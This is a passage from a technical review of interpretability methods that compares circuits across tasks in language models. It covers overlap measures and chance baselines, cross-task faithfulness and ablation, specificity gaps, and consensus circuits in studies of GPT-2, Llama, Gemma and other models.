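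This null hypothesis unrealistically treats every component as equally likely to be in a circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, and many tasks need most of the MLP blocks. Suppose two circuits each contain all 12 MLP blocks and 30 heads, with the heads chosen independently. They would share the 12 MLP blocks and about 6 heads, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.28. The expected index under the null hypothesis is only 0.16, so the overlap would typically be significant at the 1% level even though the two sets of heads are unrelated. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 over nodes for every pair of the nine tasks they compared in GPT-2 small. Over edges, the index was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

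Heads also cluster by layer. Heads that copy an answer to the output tend to be in later layers, because earlier layers have to determine which word to copy. Two circuits that both end by copying will therefore overlap more than the uniform null predicts, even if they use different heads within those layers.

A better null keeps the number of components that each circuit has in each layer, treats heads and MLP blocks separately, and randomises only which ones they are. If group $g$ (such as the heads in layer 9) has $n_g$ components, of which $a_g$ are in $A$ and $b_g$ are in $B$, the expected overlap is

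$$E\big[|A \cap B|\big] = \sum_g \frac{a_g\, b_g}{n_g}$$

Researchers can draw many random pairs of circuits under these constraints and count how often their overlap is at least as large as the observed one. Each layer has only one MLP block, so the random draws never change which MLP blocks are included, and only the heads can provide evidence of sharing. The observed overlap can then be compared with the overlap expected by chance, as a lower reference point, and the overlap between repeated extractions of one task's circuit, as an upper one.

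### IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium

The best-known overlap figure comes from Merullo and colleagues' comparison of IOI with the Colored Objects task. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does this poorly, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, after confirming that its IOI circuit has the same kinds of heads as GPT-2 small's. When each Colored Objects prompt began with a solved example, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

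The researchers used path patching to trace the circuit back from the logits. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the object in the question appeared earlier. Content-gatherer heads, chiefly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, attend from the final token to the question and pick up which object it asks about. Mover heads then attend to the three colours and copy one. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy near 50%.

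The IOI and Colored Objects circuits use largely the same mover heads and differ mainly in how other heads steer them. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name, while in Colored Objects, content gatherer heads steer them towards the right object.

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of patching. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The paper does not state the circuit sizes, but these counts imply 29 heads for IOI and 28 for Colored Objects. Both are slightly more than the threshold would give if taken literally, because the top 2% of 384 heads is about 8, so three stages would give at most about 24 heads per circuit.

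Merullo and colleagues did not calculate a chance baseline, but one can be calculated from the implied circuit sizes. Circuits of 29 and 28 heads, drawn at random from the model's 384, would share $29 \times 28 / 384 \approx 2.1$ heads on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.04. This baseline is too low because drawing heads uniformly ignores clustering by layer. If both circuits lay entirely within the same six layers, which contain 96 heads, they would share about 8.5 heads by chance, for an index of 0.17. The real circuits are more spread out, from layer 6 to layer 19, so clustering by layer can't explain an index of 0.78.

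Even a layer-matched null doesn't account for some heads being useful for many tasks. The overlap with less similar tasks gives some idea of how much this matters. Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for greater-than and for World Capitals, which has prompts like "The capital of France is". The table below uses the heads they list, and the expected overlaps (under the uniform null), shares and Jaccard indices are calculated from their counts.

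| Pair of tasks | Heads in each circuit | Heads shared | Expected by chance | Share of smaller circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and Colored Objects | 29 and 28 | 25 | 2.1 | 89% | 0.78 |
| Greater-than and IOI | 9 and 29 | 3 | 0.7 | 33% | 0.09 |
| Greater-than and Colored Objects | 9 and 28 | 4 | 0.7 | 44% | 0.12 |
| World Capitals and IOI | 7 and 29 | 4 | 0.5 | 57% | 0.13 |
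| World Capitals and Colored Objects | 7 and 28 | 4 | 0.5 | 57% | 0.13 |

The less similar tasks also share several times more heads than the uniform null predicts. Greater-than prompts repeat the first two digits of a year, so they engage some of the same induction heads. World Capitals uses some of the same mover heads to bring the answer to the final position. Overlap well above chance is therefore not enough to show that two tasks have similar circuits. Merullo and colleagues report lower overlap for these tasks, between 17% and 25%, because they count MLP blocks as well as heads. For World Capitals, including MLP blocks lowers the shared fraction from 57% to 25%.

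The 0.78 figure may also not be typical, because the researchers chose Colored Objects after noticing that it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI. They also say they did not fully solve the problem of measuring exactly how similar two circuits are, partly because the field has no well-defined criterion for when a component belongs to a circuit.

The overlap also shrank in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the logits in each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL performed the same function on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more possible paths for the same computation, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads.

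### The repair experiment

Two circuits can share 25 heads without those heads interacting the same way on both tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested the interactions using the four heads found only in the IOI circuit. On Colored Objects, three of these, the inhibition heads, are active but attend to all the colours, including the correct one, so their signal doesn't help direct the mover heads to the correct colour. The fourth, the negative mover head, mostly attends to the first token of the prompt, which is often a sign that a head is doing nothing.

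The researchers forced these four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The increase in accuracy is not the most informative result. The researchers had to specify which answers were wrong, so the intervention isn't a practical way to fix the model. Accuracy would also rise if a head simply lowered the logits of the two wrong colours, whether or not the tasks shared a circuit. The negative mover head produces its gain this way.

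The inhibition heads provide a better test, because in IOI they work mainly by changing where the movers attend. If the same connection exists in Colored Objects, forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours should turn the movers away from those colours. On the prompts that the model had originally answered correctly, this intervention reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average, raised their attention to the right colour by 2.7%, and roughly tripled their contribution to the right answer.

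This is stronger evidence than the overlap because the researchers used the IOI circuit to correctly predict how heads they had not altered would respond on a different task. The experiment also shows that the connection from the inhibition heads to the movers works on both tasks, even though the inhibition heads are counted as a difference between the circuits. The difference is in the information the inhibition heads receive. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the content gatherers identify the object too late for the inhibition heads to use it.

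The experiment does not show that the model uses this connection to solve Colored Objects unaided. In fact, disrupting the inhibition heads on the original task improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would test how specific the effect is to the inhibition heads.

### Nested circuits for continuing sequences

IOI and Colored Objects need similar operations on unrelated content. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more closely related tasks, in which the model continues sequences of numerals, number words or months. In a typical prompt, three people were born in February, March and April, and the model has to give a fourth person's birth month. The researchers removed heads and MLP blocks from GPT-2 small one at a time, and kept a component if removing it lowered the circuit's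 logit difference below 80% of the full model's.

Heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 were important in all three circuits. Removing any one of them lowered performance by more than a quarter on every task. Head 0.1 seems to detect repetition in general, while the other three have roles specific to sequences. Head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of an ordered sequence, head 7.11 passes this information to the final token, and head 9.1 promotes the next member. MLP block 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding that next member, since the model usually favours the correct answer only after this block.

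All but one of the heads in the numerals circuit were also in the number-words circuit. Lan and colleagues then measured the faithfulness of each circuit, and of the IOI circuit, on all three tasks.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The number-words circuit works well on numerals, but the numerals circuit reaches only 48% on number words. Nearly all of the numerals circuit's components are shared, but it lacks some that number words require. The IOI circuit fails on all three tasks, even though it contains head 0.1 and, in this test, every MLP block.

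In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the numerals circuit had 86 heads, 16 of which were also in both of the other circuits. Three sets of 86 heads chosen uniformly at random would share fewer than one head on average, so 16 is far above chance. The shared heads are still less than a fifth of the numerals circuit. The researchers used a shorter pruning procedure for this larger model, which may have left unnecessary heads in the circuits and so lowered the shared fraction.

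Ablating the heads of any of the three circuits made Llama-2-7B fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, while ablating 100 randomly chosen heads made it fail on 20% to 33%. Lan and colleagues take this to suggest that arithmetic shares circuits with sequence continuation. But a head selected for any task is more likely to be important in general than a random one, so removing more than 80 such heads could damage many abilities unrelated to sequences.

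### Overlap and composition in string editing

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared circuits for ten string-editing operations, including copying a string, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and shifting its first symbol to the end. They trained an encoder-decoder transformer with 58 million parameters, which processes the input string and then generates the output. The circuits were made up of individual neurons (single numbers in the output of an attention or feed-forward module) rather than whole heads.

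To find a circuit, the researchers trained a mask that specifies which neurons to keep. The training objective favours a close match to the full model's predictions and includes a penalty $\lambda$ for each neuron kept. Mask values can lie between 0 and 1 during training, but they gradually move to either 0 or 1. Five runs with different seeds found exactly the same circuit for one operation, so this method did not show the run-to-run variation of ACDC, although all five runs used the same prompts.

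Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42 and about 60% of the smaller circuit inside the larger one. How far these figures exceed chance depends on circuit size. The largest circuit kept 39% of the neurons, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.24. The circuits for copying a string and for repeating it twice kept 13% and 20%, which gives a chance index of 0.09. An observed index of 0.25 would therefore be close to chance for two of the largest circuits but well above it for two small ones.

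Like the heads, the neurons are spread unevenly. In the decoder, the copying circuit kept most of the neurons that bring in information from the input, but almost none of the neurons in the feed-forward and self-attention modules. A null model that matches both layer and module type would predict more overlap than these figures.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by taking their union, which keeps every neuron in either circuit. They set all other neurons to their average values on the first circuit's task. The circuits for repeating a string and for reversing it both failed at echoing, in which the model copies a string and repeats its last symbol. Their union solved 78% of echoing problems. The union of the swapping and reversing circuits solved 33% of shifting problems.

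Combining circuits often made them worse at their original tasks. The reversing circuit solved 96% of reversal problems alone, but only 45% after its union with the swapping circuit. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the network is modular to some degree. A union might gain abilities just because it is larger than either of its parts, so the evidence would be stronger with a comparison that adds the same number of other neurons to a circuit.

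### Why overlap does not establish a shared mechanism

The amount of overlap depends partly on the threshold, so two researchers could report quite different overlaps while both using highly faithful circuits. When Mondorf and colleagues reduced the penalty $\lambda$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, their circuit for copying a string grew from 16% to 30% of the neurons, and their circuit for repeating a string grew from 32% to 65%. Faithfulness barely changed, rising from 0.992 to 0.999 for copying and from 0.982 to 0.994 for repeating. But the Jaccard index expected by chance for circuits of these sizes rises from 0.12 to 0.26.

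Overlap also gives every member of a circuit equal weight. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative mover head has the largest direct effect on the IOI logit difference, but its absence from the Colored Objects circuit lowers the Jaccard index no more than the absence of a marginal head would. Shared heads can also differ in importance between tasks. Head 18.5 matters much more for IOI than for Colored Objects, while head 15.14 is the most important mover in Colored Objects.

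A circuit can contain almost all the right components and still not work. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than reached only 51%. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges, apparently because the smaller ones lacked the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, a single omission that hardly affects overlap.

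Hanna and colleagues then tested whether overlap between tasks predicts how well one task's circuit works on another. For each of their nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness and ran it on the other tasks. Cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. These correlations are strong partly because circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks, while nearly identical circuits usually do.

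At moderate levels, overlap is a much less reliable predictor of whether one task's circuit will work on another task. The circuits for naming the country of a given capital and naming the category of a given thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a node Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit achieved only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar index, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task. In Mondorf and colleagues' experiment, the circuits for reversing and swapping had one of the highest overlaps, yet the swapping circuit solved only 27% of reversal problems and the reversing circuit solved 1% of swapping problems.

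The Jaccard index cannot capture these asymmetries because it is the same in both directions. Hanna and colleagues tried a directional measure, the fraction of one circuit's components that also appear in the other. It correctly showed that the category circuit, which was much larger than the rest, covered many of the other circuits. But it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as categories and greater-than. Hanna and colleagues suggest that weighting each edge by its importance might work better, and encourage researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits so that others can calculate a weighted measure.

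## Testing one task's circuit on another task

Researchers can test directly whether task A's circuit can also perform task B. They either run the model on task B with only task A's circuit intact, or ablate task A's circuit and measure how much performance on task B drops. Overlap doesn't show this, because it only counts the components that the two tasks' circuits share.

### Two tests and the table each one yields

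The first test measures cross-task faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside A's circuit, $C_A$, and runs the model on task B's prompts:

$$F_{A\to B} = \frac{m_B(C_A) - m_B(\varnothing)}{m_B(M) - m_B(\varnothing)}$$

This is the MIB benchmark's faithfulness measure, except that the circuit comes from task A and the score, $m_B$, from task B. $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the fully ablated one. Hanna and colleagues used this test in 2024 and also divided the result by the faithfulness of B's own circuit. If B's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.85 on task B and A's has 0.68, the normalised value is 0.8.

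The results form a table with a row for each circuit and a column for each task. The diagonal holds each circuit's faithfulness on its own task. The table can be asymmetric, as Lan and colleagues found with their circuits for numerals and number words. Makou and colleagues applied the same idea within a single task by testing transfer between word-frequency bands.

The second test does the opposite. The researcher ablates A's circuit, leaves the rest of the model intact, and records how much accuracy task B loses:

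$$D_{A\to B} = \mathrm{acc}_B(M) - \mathrm{acc}_B(M \setminus C_A)$$

This gives a table with the same rows and columns, but each entry is a loss.

Cross-task faithfulness tests whether task A's circuit is sufficient for task B, and cross-task ablation tests whether it is necessary. The two results can conflict. Suppose both tasks rely on the same early processing but use different heads to produce their answers. With only A's circuit intact, the model fails at B because B's own heads are missing, which suggests that the circuits are separate. But the model also fails at B when A's circuit is ablated, because the early processing is gone, and this suggests that the circuits are shared. Conversely, if B has a backup route, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, the model may perform B well with only A's circuit intact and still lose little performance on B when that circuit is ablated.

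### The specificity gap

A loss is hard to interpret alone, because removing enough of a model damages any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from other tasks' circuits. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task B is

$$\text{gap}_B = D_{B\to B} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A \neq B} D_{A\to B}$$

Suppose accuracy on a task falls by 60 points when researchers ablate the task's own circuit, and by 58, 61, 55, 62 and 59 points when they ablate the circuits of five other tasks. Those five losses average 59 points, so the gap is 1 point. The task depends on its own circuit, but it depends about as much on the others. If ablating each of the other circuits had lowered accuracy by 5 points, the gap would have been 55 points.

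The gap uses one column of the table, so it compares different ablations on the same task. Comparing one circuit's effects along a row would confuse the circuit's specificity with how easily ablation disrupts performance on each task. For example, a model that guesses will get about half of true-or-false questions right but almost no two-digit sums.

A gap near zero doesn't always mean that tasks share a mechanism. The gap will also be near zero if none of the ablations does any damage, so researchers should also report how much accuracy is lost when the task's own circuit is ablated. It will be near zero too if every ablation reduces accuracy to chance, because ablating one circuit then can't do more damage than ablating another.

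### Formal and functional linguistic tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, who used cross-task faithfulness in 2024, later applied it to a hypothesis from neuroscience in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). The paper builds on evidence that one network in the human brain responds to words and grammar, but not to mathematics, music or reasoning about other people's beliefs. Mahowald and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction for language models between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. If models separate the two as the brain seems to, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from those for functional tasks.

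The researchers compared five formal tasks and five functional tasks. The formal tasks were to make a verb agree with its subject, match a pronoun to a gendered noun, choose between "ever" and "never", name a thing's category, and form the singular or plural of an invented word. The functional tasks were IOI, Colored Objects, greater-than, recalling a country's capital, and tracking which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful. These circuits averaged 0.71% of a model's edges for subject-verb agreement and 3.00% for Colored Objects.

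| Pair of tasks | Median Jaccard index over edges | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal circuits shared only slightly more edges with one another than with functional circuits, so the overlap gave no evidence of a distinct formal network. When the researchers clustered tasks by their patterns of overlap, the category-naming task grouped with IOI, Colored Objects and box tracking instead of with the other formal tasks.

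Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks better. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits performed them well, all five formal tasks formed one group. IOI, Colored Objects, greater-than and box tracking were outside it, and recalling capitals formed a separate group with the reverse task of naming a capital's country. But the median formal circuit recovered only 11% of the full model's performance on another formal task. This was more than it recovered on functional tasks, but far too little to conclude that one formal circuit can replace another.

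Circuit size explains only some of the pattern. The circuits for naming categories and for Colored Objects were large and performed other tasks best, but the box-tracking circuit was also large and did not perform other tasks as well.

The separation was clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with whole components, and again with individual neurons. The component circuits took up about 25% of the model on average, and keeping a component restores all its outgoing edges, which can raise scores. But this should raise scores for both pairs of formal tasks and mixed pairs, so it does not obviously explain the separation.

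Functional prompts are written in English, so functional circuits could contain a formal circuit. To check this, the researchers used symbolic arithmetic and a task that repeats randomly chosen tokens, neither of which involves sentences. Both circuits still overlapped with the formal circuits, with an average Jaccard index of 0.09.

In the journal version, Hanna and colleagues (2026) conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, though not every task needs all of them. This explanation fits the low scores better than the idea of a single formal network does. The study covers only five tasks of each kind, and a faithfulness threshold other than 85% could change the results.

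### Why overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, while a faithfulness test depends on what the edges do. Suppose the circuits for tasks A and B have 100 edges each, and ten of the edges in B's circuit produce most of its effect. If the circuits share only those ten edges, the Jaccard index is $10/190 \approx 0.05$, but A's circuit may still perform B fairly well. If they share only the other 90, the index is $90/110 \approx 0.82$, but A's circuit may not perform B at all.

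Hanna and colleagues argue that an ideal measure would show whether both tasks depend on the same units to the same extent. They tried comparing the importance scores of all edges directly, using cosine similarity and a weighted distance between graphs. In pilot experiments, both measures gave almost the same result for every pair of circuits, probably because EAP-IG is better at ranking edges than at estimating the size of their effects. Cross-task faithfulness avoids those estimates because it measures the combined effect of the edges on the model's output.

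Testing task A's circuit on task B can also be misleading, because a circuit scores well if it includes the parts that help with a task and leaves out those that work against the right answer, such as negative heads. A's circuit could therefore perform B well while missing negative heads that are active whenever the full model performs B.

Overlap and cross-task faithfulness give different results for the best-known pair of tasks, IOI and Colored Objects. These two tasks and box tracking formed a clear group when compared by overlap, with an average Jaccard index of 0.27. Hanna and colleagues found this grouping much less clear when they measured cross-task faithfulness over edges. The shared edges may not be enough for models of this size to perform one of these tasks using another's circuit.

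### From single prompts to a consensus circuit

Li and Subramani used cross-task ablation on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, CopyColors (a multiple-choice question about an object's colour), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B.

Instead of averaging the scores over prompts, they extracted a separate circuit from each prompt and then looked for agreement.

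1. For each prompt $i$, score every component with EAP-IG or relevance patching (RelP) and keep the top $K$ per cent. This is the prompt's circuit, $C_i$.
2. Put a component in the consensus circuit $S_P$ if it appears in at least a fraction $P$ of those circuits. The main results use $K = 10\%$ and $P = 50\%$.
3. Calculate the average share of a prompt's circuit that is in the consensus:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \operatorname{mean}_i\left(\frac{|C_i \cap S_P|}{|C_i|}\right)$$

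If a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 16 are in the consensus circuit, that prompt contributes 0.8.

In Gemma-2-2B, Reuse@50% with EAP-IG was between 91% and 100% on every task. High reuse is hard to avoid with circuits of this size, so these scores are not strong evidence of a stable mechanism. The model has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranks the MLP blocks far above most heads. The average circuit for a single prompt has 24 components, of which 20 to 24 are MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 18 of them.

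The researchers then set the consensus circuit's outputs to zero and compared the damage with a size-matched control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \mathrm{acc}(S_P \text{ ablated})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

If the full model scores 80%, ablating a random control set of components lowers this to 60%, and ablating the circuit lowers it to 12%, necessity is 0.6. Consensus circuits averaged 0.56 with EAP-IG but only 0.11 with RelP, so ablating RelP's circuits did little more damage than ablating random sets of components.

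A random control set drawn from outside the circuit can't match the makeup of the largest circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, so the random set can't include any. The comparison then partly measures whether MLP blocks matter more than attention heads, rather than whether the circuit contains the right components.

### Gaps for components and for neurons

The gaps below are in points of accuracy, averaged over the six tasks. Neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so ablating them leaves every attention head in place.

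| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, ablating another task's component circuit did as much damage as ablating the task's own. With RelP, the average gap between the two was 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models. An earlier version of the paper, which used plain EAP, reported some larger gaps in Gemma. For example, the instruction-tuned model lost 68% on CopyColors when that task's own circuit was ablated and an average of 42% when another task's circuit was ablated.

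The two methods also found different circuits for the same task. Their component circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

To look for task-specific parts within the component circuits, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared core and two sets of components found in only one circuit each, then ablated each set separately. For every task except addition, ablating the shared core did the most damage. Ablating the components found only in a task's own circuit hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For Boolean logic, IOI and CopyColors, it did little more damage than the control. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are either noise from the extraction method or parts that help with the task but can't support it alone.

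Addition was the exception, because ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, addition's whole EAP-IG circuit consists of MLP blocks, so the addition-only set, which averages about four components, must also consist of MLP blocks rather than attention heads. A few MLP blocks can therefore matter much more to one task than to others. The complete addition circuit still had almost no gap, because ablating the other tasks' circuits damaged addition about as much as ablating its own.

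The large neuron-level gaps show that tasks can depend on different neurons within the same MLP blocks. Neuron circuits for different tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks, where it ranged from 0.35 to 0.56.

Circuit size doesn't explain all of this specificity. In Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,600. Yet ablating the ARC Challenge circuit reduced accuracy on that task by more than half, while ablating the others reduced it by about 30% on average. Size is a more serious concern for CopyColors, whose circuit has nearly 6,900 neurons. Ablating it might do more damage simply because it is large.

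Neuron circuits are much less consistent across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the average Reuse@50% was 9.4%, so most of the important neurons for one prompt were not in the consensus. In the extreme case of IOI, ablating the consensus neurons left accuracy unchanged. The gap for IOI therefore doesn't show whether the task has a specific mechanism, because the consensus circuit did not include what the model needs for the task.

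### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to divide a model. These networks are trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers usually treat as features. Features might combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons.

Li and Subramani tested circuits across tasks in Gemma-2-2B, using publicly released autoencoders. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for component circuits. Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, with an average Reuse@50% of 17.3%. Most of that improvement came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Larger autoencoders did not improve consistency on the three tasks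 where Li and Subramani tried them.

A consensus across prompts can also miss important features on IOI. Ablating the 256 features common to most IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by at least 12, making that name more than 160,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

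Other groupings of features can be more specific to one task. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how ablating groups of features that tend to be active together affects accuracy on other tasks. Ablating the groups for facts about countries left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100% in most cases, even when those tasks involved other facts about countries. The groups for transforming verbs were less specific, and ablating them lowered accuracy on other tasks to 62–73% in the worst cases. These tasks consist of simple relations, such as translating a word, so the result may not apply to tasks with several steps.

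### Does the shared core undermine claims of a shared algorithm?

Merullo and colleagues took a 78% overlap in attention heads as evidence that IOI and Colored Objects use similar algorithms. Mondorf and colleagues likewise found more overlap between functionally similar string-editing operations. Li and Subramani object that a shared component may be one that every task needs. The component circuits they found overlapped even for unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions.

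The objection is right about overlap in general, but most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that every MLP block was in every task's circuit in their five models. This "MLP backbone", as they call it, ran through all the layers, so it was not just a stage of early text processing.

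Merullo and colleagues' 78% overlap excludes MLP blocks, so MLP blocks shared across tasks can't have produced it. They also used the IOI circuit to predict how heads they had not altered would respond on Colored Objects, a result that generic sharing of components would not explain.

Attention heads can still be shared for generic reasons. The three heads common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B suggest two such reasons. Head 4.10 is an attention sink, giving most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Head 15.18 attends to whatever the task is about, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in addition and 47% to both the true and false values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Finding head 15.18 in two circuits would show that both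 tasks require the model to read particular words, but not that it uses those words in the same way.

Few heads are common to all six tasks, but pairs of tasks share many more. Each circuit has roughly 30 to 45 heads, and at least nine-tenths of them are missing from at least one other task's circuit. The circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report imply that the Boolean logic circuit shares, on average, at least 13 of its 46 heads with each other circuit. If heads were chosen at random, it would share fewer than three. Thirteen of 46 is still well below the 25 of 29 IOI heads that Merullo and colleagues also found in the Colored Objects circuit, although the models, methods and circuit sizes differ. A claim that two tasks share an algorithm therefore needs a comparison of their head overlap with that of unrelated tasks.

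### What ablating whole MLP blocks can show

Setting an MLP block to zero removes everything it does, including the steps that differ between tasks and any processing that all text requires. A large loss shows that the task needs something from the block, but not which operation or whether another task needs the same one. The neuron results suggest that tasks often rely on different parts of a block.

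The gap also depends on how many blocks are ablated. Ablating 24 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 MLP blocks leaves very little of the model's normal processing. If that brings accuracy close to zero for every task, the gap will be close to zero even if the circuits differ in important ways elsewhere. The small component-level gaps are good evidence that these circuits don't isolate a task, but weaker evidence that the tasks use the same mechanism.

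Setting part of a model to zero can itself cause damage, because zero is an arbitrary value. Hanna and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study, which found that zeroing a "core linguistic region" of a model's parameters damaged its language abilities. The study also did not check whether other abilities survived, so the region might be important for everything the model does.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests with mean ablation, and the losses for component circuits correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation. The average gap with EAP-IG was 1.6 points, up from 0.7 with zero ablation, so the result does not depend on zero being an unusual value. But mean ablation still makes a block's output the same for every prompt at a given position, so it can't separate two tasks that use different information from the same block.

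A more direct test of Merullo and colleagues' claim would ablate only the heads in each circuit and leave every MLP block intact. The available circuits give mixed hints about the result. In Gemma-2-2B, RelP's circuits contain far more heads than EAP-IG's, and their gap is 13.1 points, compared with 0.4 for EAP-IG's. In Llama-3.2-3B, heads make up about half or more of most circuits from either method, yet neither method's circuits have a gap. Those circuits still include many MLP blocks, so they don't show whether the heads alone are specific to a task.

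The MLP backbone may also reconcile Li and Subramani's results with the low cross-task faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues found. If every task needs the backbone, ablating one task's circuit will hurt performance on the others. But the backbone can't perform any task alone, so one task's circuit will usually fail at another task. This remains a hypothesis because the two studies used different units and ablation methods, and no one has run both tests on the same circuits.

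### Reuse as a means of generalisation

Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable reading of this lack of specificity, which is a flaw only if tasks should have separate circuits. Training may instead lead models to develop general operations that serve many tasks, such as retrieving an item from the prompt or binding a property to an object. A model could then handle a new task by applying operations it already has. On this view, the shared core is worth studying in its own right.

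Their experiments don't test this, but *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) offers some indirect support. In case studies of arithmetic and Boolean expressions, it reports that circuit stability (roughly, how consistently a model uses the same circuit across inputs) predicts generalisation to longer problems and to problems with a different structure. However, a circuit can be stable within one task without being shared with any other.

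Evidence from training doesn't show a simple relationship between consistency and ability either. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, through about 4 trillion tokens. With a stricter 95% consensus threshold, reuse within each task was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%, and then fell. Accuracy on addition, ARC and CopyColors stayed near chance until a final stage of training on selected data. During that stage, reuse rose on CopyColors but fell on IOI. It is still unknown whether reuse on one task predicts performance on related tasks.

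### Consequences for editing a model

Editing a component-level circuit is a poor way to remove or change one behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the addition circuit would remove every MLP block. Even with a smaller circuit, changing the weights of a block it shares with other tasks could affect those tasks.

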